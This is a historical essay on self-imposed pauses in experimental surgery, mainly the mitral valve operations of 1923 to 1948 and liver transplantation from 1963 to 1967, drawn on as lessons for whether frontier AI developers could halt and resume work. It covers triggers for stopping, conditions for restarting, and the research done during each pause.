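# What self-imposed pauses in experimental surgery teach about halting frontier AI

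## What a clinical moratorium is, and why it is compared with halting AI

A clinical moratorium is a pause in using an experimental treatment on patients, usually because too many are dying, while research on the treatment continues. Surgeons have observed several since the 1920s. They stopped operating on diseased heart valves for about two decades. In the 1960s they stopped transplanting livers, and a few years later most of them stopped transplanting hearts. They eventually resumed all three operations, which are now routine. For the most part, no law or government agency made them stop.

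People who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face a similar choice. Several of their companies have published policies under which they might pause, and in 2026 some of the companies' leaders and staff called for slower progress. Whether a pause could work depends partly on a question surgeons have already had to face, which is whether people who are building something dangerous can stop because the results are bad and resume when the evidence supports it.

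### Fox and Swazey's concept

The term "clinical moratorium" comes from the sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey, who set it out in a 1970 chapter on surgery of the heart's mitral valve. The chapter appeared in *Experimentation with Human Subjects*, a book that grew out of a working group on research ethics. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethical Aspects of Experimentation on Human Subjects*, the group had the Nazi years in mind and discussed legal and political issues as well as scientific ones. Fox and Swazey then studied transplant and dialysis centres at first hand for their book *The Courage to Fail* (1974). *Assessing the Artificial Heart* (Swazey, Watkins and Fox, 1986) later applied the idea to mechanical hearts.

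Fox (1974) gives the clearest short description of a clinical moratorium in *Ethical and Existential Developments in Contemporaneous American Medicine*. She describes it as a suspension of the use of an experimental procedure on patients. It usually comes when the uncertainties and risks of a new treatment are very high and have just become obvious. Often the death rate "seems unbearable or unjustifiable". As the word "seems" implies, the decision to stop depends on somebody's judgement about the deaths.

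Fox also writes that the pressure to stop comes partly from the doctors' own reaction to what is happening to their patients, and partly from colleagues, the hospital, patients and their families, research funders and, less often, the courts. A self-imposed pause can therefore still be a response to outside pressure. For heart transplants, she points to the medical profession, prospective donors and recipients and their families, and the news media, which kept publishing "box scores" of the operations. Jonsen (2012), in *The Ethics of Organ Transplantation*, gives the surgeons more credit. He calls the same pause "a genuine ethical action" by people who voluntarily stopped until they were sure that the operation really benefited patients. Neither account mentions a legal order behind the general stop, but Fox studied it as it happened, and her account leaves more room for motives other than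 conscience.

Doctors also face pressure to keep going. Fox describes American medicine as energetic and often aggressive in its belief that vigorous effort will improve health. She also mentions rivalry. When a British doctor announced in 1974 that he had produced babies by in vitro fertilisation, she suspected that some of the hostile reaction came from researchers who had hoped to be first. Fung, a transplant surgeon, writes in *Despite the odds, the transplant field has progressed rapidly* that he and his colleagues operate because they know the alternative is prolonged illness and death. A patient with weeks to live may reasonably accept an operation that kills most of the people who have it, so even a very high death rate does not automatically halt an experimental operation.

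### Four kinds of halt

Writers use the word "moratorium" loosely, and Fox applies it to a court ruling, an act of Congress and an appeal by scientists to other scientists. It helps to distinguish four things.

In a self-imposed pause, the people doing the work decide to stop without being legally ordered to. Clinical moratoria in surgery have mostly been of this type, but a self-imposed pause can also begin before anyone has died. In July 1974, a committee of molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" certain experiments that put new genetic material into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, but the biologists were worried about what might happen.

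A regulator has legal power to order that work stop, and a court or legislature can do the same. Fox gives two American examples. In July 1973 three Michigan judges ruled that surgeons could not perform experimental brain surgery for behavioural problems on people held involuntarily in state institutions. A year later Congress halted most federally supported research on living fetuses and gave a commission four months to study the subject and make recommendations. An order can be hard to distinguish from a voluntary stop, and the distinction can differ between countries. *Follow Your Heart*, an article on the British surgeon Terence English, describes the British stop in heart transplants as a moratorium imposed on surgeons after a series of failures that began in 1968, whereas in Jonsen's account transplant surgeons chose to stop.

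A slowdown reduces the rate of work without ending it. The AI proposals of 2026 were mostly for a slowdown, called "pacing," in which development would continue but AI models would gain capabilities more slowly. Slowdowns are hard to tell from pauses when many teams decide separately. Surgeons performed 105 heart transplants worldwide in 1968, but by 1974, Fox writes, only an occasional one took place. In between, people in the field argued about whether a moratorium had already happened.

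A pause differs from a permanent ban mainly in that someone has said how it will end. In the 1970s, Cleveland, Ohio, passed an ordinance that prohibited research on aborted fetuses. Fox counts it as a local way of enforcing a moratorium, but she mentions no date or finding that would lift it.

### The medicine

Organ failure means that a heart, liver or kidney no longer works well enough to keep the body alive. Dialysis machines can do the work of failed kidneys for years. In the 1960s nothing comparable existed for the heart or liver, so a patient whose heart or liver had failed would die without a transplant.

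The main obstacle to transplanting organs was rejection, in which the immune system attacks and destroys the new organ as foreign tissue. Jonsen recounts that surgeons in Boston avoided this in December 1954 by transplanting a kidney between identical twins, whose tissues were genetically alike, and that the recipient lived for another eight years. Almost nobody who needs an organ has an identical twin, so other patients needed immunosuppression, drugs that restrain rejection but make infections more likely.

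Louis Washkansky, the first person to receive a human heart, faced both dangers. Christiaan Barnard operated on him in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. Washkansky received radiation and a combination of drugs to prevent rejection, and he died 18 days later. *‘Dirty pigs’ and the xenotransplantation paradox* attributes his death to pneumonia that followed from suppressing his immune system. *Heart Transplant*, a more recent medical history, lists both pneumonia and acute rejection. If the second account is right, the treatment left him open to infection and still did not prevent rejection. Cyclosporine, an immunosuppressive drug that doctors first used in patients in 1978, greatly improved the balance between the two risks.

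Doctors usually judge a transplant operation by one-year survival, the share of patients alive a year after surgery. Washkansky would count as a failure on this measure, while Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, who lived 594 days, would count as a success. The measure is simple and hard to dispute, but it takes a year to collect. Nobody could have calculated it for heart transplants before December 1968, and by then surgeons had done about a hundred.

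They could move that fast because a new operation did not need a licence. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. No agency approves new operations in the same way. Mastroianni (2006), in *Liability, Regulation and Policy in Surgical Innovation*, explains that surgeons develop most new techniques in the operating room or on simulators, and that very few go through the testing applied to other new treatments. If a surgeon regards a new procedure as research, a review committee may have to approve it. If the surgeon regards it as treatment for a particular patient, the main checks are ordinary medical practice and the threat of a malpractice suit. Some surgeons defend this arrangement because they think formal review would slow progress and so harm patients. The arrangement has largely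 survived. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* notes that new procedures still tend to escape committee review when the aim is to help an individual patient.

A 1985 case shows how odd the dividing line could be. When a patient's transplanted heart failed within about a day, the Arizona surgeon Jack Copeland put in a mechanical heart that the FDA had not authorised. It kept the man alive for about 12 hours, until Copeland transplanted a second human heart. The patient died a day and a half later. The mechanical heart required the FDA's permission, but the two transplants did not. In written testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Status of the Artificial Heart Program* (1986), Copeland said his concern had been for his patient's life and "not for regulations or the FDA".

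### Triggers and restart conditions

New operations had no licence that could be withdrawn, so a halt generally had to begin with surgeons looking at their own results. An outcome trigger is a result that leads to a pause. People can set it in advance, for example as a minimum survival rate, or recognise it at the time. Fox's description fits the second kind, with deaths mounting until they seem unjustifiable.

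It is hard to know when to stop, because surgeons cannot tell from a death rate alone whether an operation is hopeless or immature. Jonsen reports that only 10 of 160 heart transplant recipients were still alive by June 1970, but the early results of treatments that later succeeded could look just as bad. Mastroianni quotes a list of innovations that doctors introduced without rigorous review. It includes the first clinical use of kidney dialysis, in which 14 of 15 patients died, though dialysis later became standard care. Swazey and colleagues made a similar point about the artificial heart, whose results seemed dubious but resembled those of many other new therapies when doctors first tried them on desperately ill people. Surgeons also need some idea of why patients are dying, and of whether they would learn anything from the next operation that they could not learn from work on animals.

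A restart condition is what must be shown, and to whom, before paused work resumes. According to Jonsen, transplant surgeons believed that better technique, better patient selection and stronger drugs would eventually make heart transplants work, and by the mid-1970s they felt confident enough to return. Surgeons who wanted to operate were largely the ones judging the evidence. The biologists of 1974 were hardly more exact about their restart condition, asking for a halt until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

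Their appeal was precautionary, meaning that it came before any bad outcome, and so was a later one about organs from animals. *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all transplants from animals into humans, because the individual patient would benefit while other people would share the risk, chiefly of new infections. Many arguments for halting AI have this form, since they concern harms that have not yet occurred and that would fall on people who never agreed to them. The pauses by heart and liver surgeons were narrower. They came after harm had appeared in the surgeons' own results, and nearly all the patients harmed were already dying.

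### The AI

A frontier AI model gets its abilities from training. A company feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts and responds well. Further rounds of training shape how it behaves and teach it to carry out tasks. Developers do not program these abilities directly, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

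Release means letting people outside the company use the model. A company can offer it as an online service, which it can later change or withdraw. It can also publish the model's numbers, known as weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy the company cannot recall. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no supervision. Companies run agents on their own systems before any release. A company that promises to "pause" therefore has to specify what it will stop, because it could hold back a release while still training the model and using it internally.

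Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Heart surgery in 1968 was similar in some respects. A fairly small number of expert teams knew of one another's work, competed to be first, and could go ahead largely on their own judgement. AI companies have had much the same freedom for most of the field's history. The two fields are compared mainly because, in both, a decision to stop would have to come, at least at first, from people with strong reasons to continue.

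### What documented cases can prove

The surgical pauses worth comparing with AI are the ones that left good records, such as published death counts and, for transplants, the work of Fox and Swazey, two observers who had been inside the hospitals. They were not promoters of the field, so their evidence is unlikely to flatter surgeons. History News Network's *Hero or Victim?* describes their study of the artificial heart given to Barney Clark, a patient in Utah, as the most critical ethical analysis of that case. *How is organ transplantation depicted in internal medicine and transplantation journals* recounts that they gave up studying transplantation in 1992, partly because of what they saw as a triumphalist attitude among its professionals.

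But choosing cases because they are well documented skews the sample in another way. Valve surgery and liver and heart transplants all worked in the end, which makes the pauses look wise in hindsight and gives historians a reason to write about them. Historians are less likely to have written about an operation that surgeons quietly dropped and never took up again. The famous pauses also don't show how often surgeons should have stopped and did not. Mastroianni cites a list of procedures that did harm and had no proven benefit, including freezing the stomach to treat ulcers and tying off an artery in the chest to relieve heart pain. A handful of successful cases can show that a self-imposed pause is possible and, in some detail, how one came about, but not how likely another group under similar pressure would be to do the same.

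## Mitral valve surgery, 1923 to 1948: a pause that lasted two decades

Fox and Swazey's concept came from surgery to open a narrowed mitral valve. Surgeons tried the operation on ten patients in the 1920s, and by 1929 nine of the patients had died. The operations then stopped until the 1940s. Within a few years of their return, large hospitals treated them as standard.

The mitral valve sits between the heart's left atrium, which receives blood from the lungs, and its left ventricle, which pumps blood to the rest of the body. Two flaps, called leaflets, open to let blood through and close to stop it flowing back. Rheumatic fever in childhood can scar the leaflets and fuse their edges, which narrows the opening, a condition called mitral stenosis. Blood backs up into the lungs, and patients become breathless, cough up blood and may have to sleep propped up to avoid suffocating. Baker, Brock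 and colleagues (1952), in *Valvotomy for Mitral Stenosis*, put the average time from serious symptoms to complete incapacity at seven years.

The idea of cutting the valve open came before the first attempt on a patient. *Surgery in Mitral Stenosis* (1902) reports that the physician Sir Thomas Lauder Brunton had tried it on dead bodies and was moving on to anaesthetised animals.

### Ten patients

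On 20 May 1923, at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, the surgeon Elliott Cutler and the cardiologist Samuel Levine operated on a girl of 11 or 12 who had been confined to bed for eight months. Cutler split her breastbone, pushed a slender knife through the wall of the left ventricle and felt his way up to what he took to be the mitral valve. He cut one side of the opening, then turned the knife and cut the other. He could not see what he was cutting, and the heart reacted so badly to handling that he did not try again.

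The girl went home somewhat better. Cutler and Levine concluded from this one patient that surgery for mitral stenosis "bears no special risk" (quoted in Bortolotti, Vendramin and colleagues, *Closed Mitral Valvotomy*, 2023). Harvey Cushing, the hospital's chief surgeon, was just as hopeful. He thought they were on the eve of a new surgical specialty, according to a bibliographic entry for the team's long 1924 paper, *The surgical treatment of mitral stenosis*.

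In 1929, Cutler and his colleague Claude Beck reviewed all ten known operations for mitral stenosis, seven of them Cutler's own. Their paper is reprinted in the Wood Library-Museum's *Anesthesia for Operations on the Heart*.

| Year | Operators | Patient | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Cutler and Levine | Girl, 11 | Knife | Lived 4½ years |
| 1923 | Allen and Graham | Woman, 32 | Viewing tube inserted into the heart | Died during the operation |
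| 1923 | Cutler, Levine and Beck | Woman, 35 | Knife | Died after 10 hours |
| 1924 | Cutler, Levine and Beck | Man, 26 | Knife | Died after 20 hours |
| 1924 | Cutler, Levine and Beck | Woman, 19 | Cutting punch | Died on the sixth day |
| 1924 | Cutler, Levine and Beck | Woman, 21 | Cutting punch | Died on the third day |
| 1925 | Souttar | Woman, 19 | Finger | Alive in 1929 |
| 1925 | Pribram | Woman, 28 | Cutting punch | Died on the sixth day |
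| 1926 | Cutler and Beck | Man, 34 | Cutting punch | Died after 16 hours |
| 1928 | Cutler and Beck | Man, 47 | Cutting punch | Died after 3 hours |

Cutler's team built the punch, which they called a cardiovalvulotome, in response to the two deaths that followed the first operation. Autopsies showed that the knife had barely enlarged either valve, so they designed the punch to cut out a piece of the valve and remove it.

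This was a mistake because the narrowing comes from leaflets that have fused along their edges. Separating them along the line of fusion gives a wider opening that can still close. A hole punched through a leaflet stays open, so blood leaks backwards each time the ventricle contracts, and a heart already close to failure has to cope with the sudden leak. Bortolotti and colleagues blame massive leakage for the deaths that followed Cutler's first case.

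Judging by the case notes, this explains only some of the deaths. The punch went through a leaflet in the 19-year-old treated in 1924, and it removed valve tissue from Pribram's patient and from the man treated in 1926. But it missed the valve in the 21-year-old, who died with the opening no wider than before. Fluid around the heart probably contributed to the death of the 26-year-old man, and the last patient bled heavily from an accidental tear. Cutler and Beck considered finding their way around inside a beating heart one of their most serious problems.

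They had also noticed the promise of stretching a valve, which later surgeons accused them of missing. In their review, which included two earlier operations on other valves, they pointed out that the only two of the twelve patients still living were the two whose valves a surgeon had stretched with a finger. They thought the method worth trying and suggested building a small dilator for it. They also wondered whether their first patient had survived because the knife had changed her valve so little.

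Nobody announced the pause in mitral valve surgery, set a date for reviewing it or decided what would end it. *Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery*, a modern review article, says that a moratorium "was called" in 1929, but Cutler and Beck did not call one. They wanted "a few more attempts" and concluded that the death rate alone should not deter further work in the clinic or the laboratory. They had spent seven years failing to produce mitral stenosis in animals, so they saw no way to test the basic idea except on patients.

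### Why Souttar operated only once

Henry Souttar operated at the London Hospital on 6 May 1925. He opened the left side of the chest, made a small cut in the tip of the atrium and slid his finger through it to the valve. He had planned to cut the valve. According to the Daily Mail's *Saved by a Miracle*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in January 1926, he examined it and decided to stretch it instead, and his patient later reported that she felt perfectly well. She lived for at least five more years.

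Souttar never did the operation again because no physician sent him another patient. Sellors, who operated on mitral valves in the years after the war, states this in *Surgical Aspects of Rheumatic Heart Disease* (1969). Physicians cared for heart patients, and a surgeon could operate only on those they referred.

They doubted both the safety of the operation and the theory behind it. In October 1925 the *British Medical Journal* printed two letters in reply to Souttar under the heading *Surgical Treatment of Mitral Stenosis* (1925). J. Strickland Goodall and L. C. Rogers, of the National Hospital for Diseases of the Heart, congratulated him, but thought that the patients who most needed surgery had valves almost as hard as cartilage, which would require a cutting instrument. Martin Raven objected that rheumatic disease did its main damage to the heart muscle, at least in the young. If he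 was right, widening the valve would do little good.

Raven's view became the standard one. Sellors recalled being taught as a young man that damage to the heart muscle was the dominant factor. As long as nobody operated, no patient could recover and prove the teaching wrong, and animal experiments didn't help. Surgeons had originally stopped because patients died. Over the years physicians added another reason, that the operation would be useless even if patients survived it, but they had much less evidence for this one.

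This makes the mitral case an awkward example of a self-imposed pause. No court or agency was involved, but the surgeons did not choose to stop. Cutler and Beck had argued for continuing, and Souttar's patient had survived. Colleagues in another specialty ended the work by declining to refer patients.

### The deaths that came with the return

*History of Surgery for Mitral Stenosis* (2022) credits three Americans, Horace Smithy, Charles Bailey and Dwight Harken, with rediscovering the operation. It succeeded because Bailey, who worked in Philadelphia, thought of separating the leaflets along the lines where they had fused.

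Bailey lost several patients before his first success. Lam (2023), in a commentary for New England Public Media, describes each death. Bailey's second patient died within two days. In the third he separated the leaflets but damaged them, and the patient died with a leaking valve, much as some of Cutler's had. By June 1948 he feared that he was down to his last chance. That month he operated on a patient at Philadelphia General Hospital, who died on the table. The same day he drove to Episcopal Hospital and operated on a 24-year-old woman, who lived to 62. Moore (1995), in *A Miracle and a Privilege*, counts only two deaths before the success, so the number is uncertain. Either way, nothing obliged Bailey to stop and explain a death at one hospital before he operated at another.

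Harken had his first success in Boston within the same week. Tuzcu and Kapadia (2013) put the two operations four days apart, while Bortolotti and colleagues put them six days apart. He too began with a cutting instrument similar to Cutler's and was willing to accept some leakage, though he later widened valves with his index finger, as Souttar had. Six of his first ten patients died. He went home and told his wife that he was finished with heart surgery, but a visit from his medical colleague Laurence Ellis changed his mind. Fourteen of his next 15 patients lived.

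Another pause nearly followed. Moore, Harken's chief at the Brigham, writes that the deaths in those early years so discouraged the junior surgeons that they privately asked him to suspend mitral surgery for a few months. He refused because he thought that results were improving quickly and that many of the deaths reflected how ill the patients were. Harken also discussed every death openly at the weekly staff meeting, explaining what had gone wrong and what he would change. Moore admired Harken and was defending his own decision decades afterward, but later figures support him. In 1964 Harken and Ellis reported on 1,571 patients, with a death rate of 0.6% among those who had been moderately disabled and 17% among the most severely ill.

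Baker and colleagues in London, who began operating in September 1948, kept the clearest record of how fast the results changed. Seven of their first 20 patients died, then one of the next 30 and five of the next 50. Of the first 50 patients, 49 were in the two most disabled of the team's five grades, so the team had not achieved this by choosing easier cases. The team had also dealt with the problem that had stopped Souttar, which was that cardiologists withheld patients. A cardiologist now independently assessed every patient, including those referred straight to the surgeon, and shared the decision to operate. Of the first 50 patients, 32 had good or excellent results, and some who had been completely disabled went back to work, which was hard to reconcile with the theory that the heart muscle was beyond recovery.

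### What had changed since 1929

Anaesthesia was one difference. When a surgeon opens the space around a lung, the lung collapses unless somebody keeps it inflated. Allen and Graham had to abandon one stage of their 1923 operation for this reason, and their patient stopped breathing at the next. Cutler usually went in through the breastbone, which left that space closed, but he had to reach the valve through the ventricle, from which it was hard to find. By the 1940s anaesthetists could manage an open chest more reliably and had gained experience from new operations on the large vessels near the heart. Robert Gross tied off an abnormal vessel in a child in 1938, and Alfred Blalock began rerouting blood to the lungs of "blue babies" a few years later.

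Surgeons could also cope better with bleeding. Moore recalls that doctors still made limited use of blood transfusion in 1941. The war greatly expanded its use. Cutler and Beck's last patient, whose blood pressure fell to 40 after the tear in his heart, might have had a better chance twenty years later. According to Sellors, surgeons were learning in about 1947 to cut into any chamber of the heart without too great a risk of haemorrhage.

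Harken had learned much of this on soldiers. *The Matter of the Heart* (Morris, 2025) describes him as one of the most highly regarded surgeons in the US medical corps at 34, after training in London with Britain's leading chest surgeon. By Moore's count he removed 145 bullets and shell fragments from soldiers' hearts, several of them loose inside the chambers, in 134 operations without a death. These operations showed that a surgeon could open a beating heart and close it again, but they were little guide to how a patient with rheumatic disease would fare, because the soldiers were mostly young men whose hearts had been healthy before they were wounded.

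Nobody had said beforehand that surgeons were waiting for any of these advances. Cutler and Beck came closest with their list of unanswered questions, but they gave it as a reason to keep operating. Bailey and Harken decided for themselves to operate; no committee reviewed the progress in anaesthesia or transfusion and declared that heart surgery could resume. Edward Churchill, a senior Harvard surgeon who still thought the operation futile in 1948, had a say in Harken's appointment at the Brigham, but Moore was hiring Harken mainly to operate on lungs.

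### Prudence or neglect

According to Sellors, surgeons used to complain that the "dead hand of medical cardiology" had held them back for 25 years. He thought this was not quite fair, because surgery had not been ready either.

The case for prudence is stronger than Souttar's later fame suggests. His patient's valve was only moderately narrowed and let his finger through easily, and Cutler and Beck noted that her physical signs had apparently not changed since the operation. One such patient could not show that the method would work on the hard, tight valves Goodall and Rogers had described. Surgeons using the same method in 1930 would probably have lost more patients than the pioneers of 1948, who lost a third or more of their early patients even with better anaesthesia and more blood for transfusion.

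But waiting did not correct the main technical error, which was cutting the valve instead of stretching it. Cutler and Beck published the evidence for stretching in 1929, yet nearly twenty years later Harken still started with a cutting instrument and Bailey still lost a patient to a torn valve. Surgeons might have learned this much sooner from a few cautious operations in the 1930s, using a finger or a dilator on patients with no other hope. The delay also harmed patients. Mitral stenosis was common, many of those who had it were under 40, and someone who became seriously ill in 1929 could expect to be an invalid by 1936.

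The deaths of the 1920s gave surgeons good reason to stop using the punch, but poor reason to give up on every method of opening the valve. A lack of supporting techniques can't explain the whole delay, since surgeons were operating successfully on vessels beside the heart by 1938. The war explains some of the remaining delay. The rest looks like neglect, which was easy because no one was responsible for checking whether the reasons for stopping still held. Physicians who believed that the heart muscle was the problem had no cause to reconsider valve surgery. Attempts resumed only when some surgeons were willing to lose patients in the process.

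## Liver transplantation, 1963 to 1967: seven deaths and a voluntary worldwide stop

Surgeons stopped replacing human livers in January 1964 and began again in July 1967. The team that had done most of the operations spent the pause working out how to keep patients alive. Mitral valve surgery had no such team after 1929, which is one reason its pause lasted much longer.

Most of the evidence comes from Thomas Starzl of the University of Colorado in Denver, the surgeon who led that team. He described the events in a memoir, *The Puzzle People* (1992), and in a textbook chapter, *History of Liver and Multivisceral Transplantation* (Starzl, Murase and colleagues, 2005). He is frank about the deaths in both, but he was defending his life's work, and the two accounts differ on what surgeons stopped doing.

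### The seven operations

To replace a liver, surgeons cut out the diseased one and join a donor's liver to the patient's blood vessels and bile duct. By early 1963 Starzl's team had done this in nearly 200 dogs, though none had lived for long. Their evidence about rejection in humans came from four patients who, from November 1962, received kidneys from donors other than identical twins. Azathioprine, an immunosuppressive drug, delayed rejection in these patients, and large doses of the steroid prednisone could usually reverse it. The first patient had lived with his new kidney for just over three months when Starzl attempted a human liver transplant.

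| Date | City | Age | Disease | Days survived | Main causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1963 | Denver | 3 | Biliary atresia (missing bile ducts) | 0 | Bleeding during the operation |
| 5 May 1963 | Denver | 48 | Liver cancer, cirrhosis | 22 | Clots in the lungs, infection |
| 3 June 1963 | Denver | 68 | Bile duct cancer | 7.5 | Clots in the lungs |
| 10 July 1963 | Denver | 52 | Liver cancer, cirrhosis | 6.5 | Bleeding from the gut, clots and fluid in the lungs, liver failure |
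| 16 September 1963 | Boston | 58 | Colon cancer that had spread to the liver | 11 | Lung inflammation, liver abscesses, liver failure |
| 4 October 1963 | Denver | 29 | Liver cancer | 23 | Infection, leaking bile, clots in the lungs |
| January 1964 | Paris | 75 | Colon cancer that had spread to the liver | 0 | Bleeding during the operation |

The first patient, Bennie Solis, was already unconscious and on a ventilator. Because of high pressure in his veins and scars from earlier surgery, the surgeons needed several hours just to open his abdomen. His blood would not clot, and he bled to death before they could finish.

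The team then recruited a clotting expert, Kurt von Kaulla, who worked out which clotting substances such patients lacked and how to replace them. The next four Denver patients survived surgery but later died. While each patient had no liver, the surgeons had used plastic tubes to carry blood from the lower body back towards the heart. Clots formed in the tubes, travelled to the lungs and caused or contributed to all four deaths. Starzl and colleagues suspect that the team had overcorrected the clotting problem, so the remedy for the first death probably helped to cause the next four. The team had used the tubes because dogs died without them, but surgeons later learned that most human patients did not need them.

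Seven patients are too few to establish an operation's death rate, but the autopsies explained a good deal. The livers of the patients who died after 7.5 and 22 days were remarkably free of rejection, and prednisone had easily reversed the attacks that did occur. A few years earlier, most immunologists had considered the immune barrier to transplantation impenetrable. But nobody had lived beyond 23 days, so surgeons learned nothing about rejection months after a transplant. The clots were easier to address, because surgeons could change how they managed a patient's blood. The autopsies also found that two of the cancer patients had tiny tumours outside the liver, which a transplant could not have removed.

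### How the stop came about

Only three teams had tried the operation, so it stopped worldwide when all three held back. The Boston team, led by Francis Moore, and the Paris team had each lost their only patient. In Denver, according to *The Puzzle People*, "a pall settled over the liver program" after the October death. Starzl calls this the start of a self-imposed moratorium, but he describes no vote, announcement or agreement between the centres.

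Starzl had a reason to stop beyond the deaths themselves. By September 1963 his team had transplanted about 30 kidneys and could see that organs from unrelated donors did worse than those from relatives. Livers could come only from the dead, who would nearly always be unrelated to the patient. He concluded that he needed either stronger immunosuppression or a way of matching donors to recipients. This was a sort of condition for restarting, though he set no numerical threshold and nobody else had to agree that he had met it. He did not act on his conclusion at once, and did his fifth liver transplant eight days after presenting the kidney results at a meeting in Washington.

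Starzl and colleagues write that the stop was voluntary, but that widespread criticism of replacing a vital organ by such a formidable operation "reinforced" it. In April 1964 Starzl reported all the failures to the American Surgical Association and sensed polite disapproval. Several universities that considered him for senior posts between 1964 and 1968 wanted him to run a kidney programme but not to pursue liver transplantation, so a surgeon who continued the operation risked his career even though no one had forbidden it.

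The pause was also narrower than its reputation suggests. *The Liver*, a University of Pittsburgh archive page on Starzl's career, states that all human liver transplant activity ceased until the summer of 1967. *The Puzzle People* contradicts this. In 1965 Starzl's team gave three patients an extra liver and left the diseased one in place, which seemed less drastic. Five other teams in the United States, Britain and Australia tried the same operation between 1965 and 1967. All the attempts failed, and the longest survivor in Denver lived 35 days. The 2005 chapter also lists a chimpanzee-to-human transplant in July 1966 among its milestones. Surgeons had paused liver replacement, but they decided for themselves what counted as replacement, and patients kept dying in closely related experiments.

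### Research during the pause

In the autumn of 1963 the Denver team began transplanting livers into dogs about four times a week, and continued for 14 months. Kendrick Porter, a pathologist in London, examined the tissue. On 23 March 1964 the team operated on the first dog to live out its natural life with a transplanted liver. About one in five of the dogs treated with azathioprine survived for a very long time, and many no longer needed the drug after three or four months. Starzl thought these experiments showed that a liver transplant was feasible, but not that it was practical. They also gave the team evidence it had lacked when it first operated on patients. Starzl and colleagues remark that modern review boards would not have allowed the first kidney transplants because no animals had yet survived long-term. Such boards would have rejected the 1963 liver operations for the same reason.

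The laboratory work also addressed the clots. The team showed that a dog could survive without the bypass tubes if surgeons tied off its bile duct some weeks earlier, which encouraged new veins to grow around the liver. Many patients with chronic liver disease have grown such veins. According to the University of Pittsburgh, surgeons then stopped using the tubes for almost 20 years, until they had a safer, pump-driven version.

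The team developed a stronger immunosuppressant by injecting horses with human lymphocytes, the white blood cells that attack a transplant. The horses made antibodies against these cells, which the team purified into a drug called antilymphocyte globulin. They tested a version made for dogs on kidney and liver transplants. In June and July 1966 they began giving the human version to kidney patients, together with azathioprine and prednisone. The injections were so painful that patients paced the floors afterwards, but rejection almost disappeared while they were receiving the drug. Patients could not take it for long because they began to react against the horse protein, and it made viral infections more common.

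Kidney patients, who could often return to dialysis if a transplant failed, provided human evidence while the liver operation was suspended. Starzl and Paul Terasaki of the University of California, Los Angeles, also studied tissue matching in these patients, and in 1964 Starzl closed the kidney programme for half a year to prepare the trial. Matching made no visible difference unless the donor was a perfectly matched relative. This was disappointing, but it was good news for liver patients, who could not wait for a well-matched donor and would apparently lose little by accepting a poor match. By 1967, however, the team had published only preliminary results, and Terasaki was not convinced until 1970.

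The last problem was the condition of the donated livers. American law did not yet recognise brain death, so surgeons had to wait for a donor's heart to stop while the liver ran short of oxygen. They believed they then had only two or three hours to transplant it. Lawrence Brettschneider, a surgeon on loan from the US Navy, built a machine that pumped chilled blood through the liver inside a high-pressure oxygen chamber. It kept dog livers usable for up to a day, and the team used it for all of its first successful human transplants.

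### The restart of July 1967

Starzl and his colleagues decided for themselves that they were ready to resume, though not all of them agreed. *The Puzzle People* describes debates at a Denver swimming club in May 1967, where the team worried openly about the political damage more failures could do. Many were exhausted and doubted that they could succeed. Carl Groth, a young Swedish surgeon who had joined them the year before, sided with Starzl and helped win the argument.

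Starzl had also defended the plan in public. In April 1967 he told the American College of Physicians that every liver recipient so far had died within about five weeks. He argued that surgeons should publish their failures in full and that scrutiny by other scientists would quickly eliminate harmful procedures. He did not have a formal committee in mind, and Congress did not pass the law that led to federally required review boards until 1974.

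The nearest thing to a veto came from the university's own Department of Medicine, which cared for adults and did not support the trial. The paediatrics department, under Henry Kempe, did. The team went ahead with the paediatricians' support, so its next seven patients were all under 18, and their parents consented for them. The refusal changed who was exposed to the risk but did not reduce their number.

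The first of the seven children was Julie Rodriguez, a 19-month-old girl with liver cancer, who received her transplant on 23 July 1967. All seven survived the weeks in which the earlier patients had died. Four died two to six months after surgery, when part of the new liver died and gut bacteria infected it. A later study in dogs suggested that doctors had given too little immunosuppression, which let rejection cut off some of the liver's blood supply. The 1963 patients had died too soon for this problem to appear. The other three children lived for 400 days, 14 months and nearly two and a half years. Cancer killed Julie and one of the others, and the third died of chronic rejection after surgeons attempted a second transplant.

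Three of seven patients had lived for a year, compared with none of the first seven. When Starzl reported the early results in April 1968, Moore praised the surgeons for pausing on their own, without any consultant boards. His praise partly applied to himself, since he had led one of the three teams that stopped transplanting livers. In the late 1940s, however, he had refused his junior staff's request to suspend mitral surgery.

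### Twelve years of poor results

The new operations soon gave surgeons reasons to stop again. By early 1969 Starzl had concluded that liver transplants were feasible but impractical as a treatment. The results were worse in Cambridge, England, where the surgeon Roy Calne had started the second lasting programme. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* (Hann and Neuberger, 2023) reports that only one of the first 25 patients there survived more than a year.

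Neither programme stopped. By the end of 1979 the Colorado team had treated 170 patients, including those from 1963. Of these, 56 lived for at least a year and only 34 for five years. Starzl and Porter reviewed the first 93 cases one by one in 1975 and found that the drugs left almost no margin for error. A dose that controlled rejection often led to a fatal infection, and a smaller dose let rejection destroy the liver. Healthier patients would probably have done better, but Starzl thought it unethical to operate on them with such unreliable drugs. A few striking recoveries kept the two teams going. Kimberly Hudson, a child who received a liver in Denver in 1970, was still alive more than 20 years later.

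Cyclosporine finally improved patients' odds of survival. Calne first gave it to kidney patients in 1978, but the drug was nearly abandoned. Its manufacturer, Sandoz, had already decided once to drop it for lack of a market, until Calne and a colleague flew to Switzerland and persuaded the company to continue. Calne's early patients suffered kidney damage, and three developed cancers of the white blood cells. Starzl combined the drug with prednisone so that he could use less of it. Between March and September 1980 he gave the combination to 12 liver patients, and 11 of them lived for at least a year.

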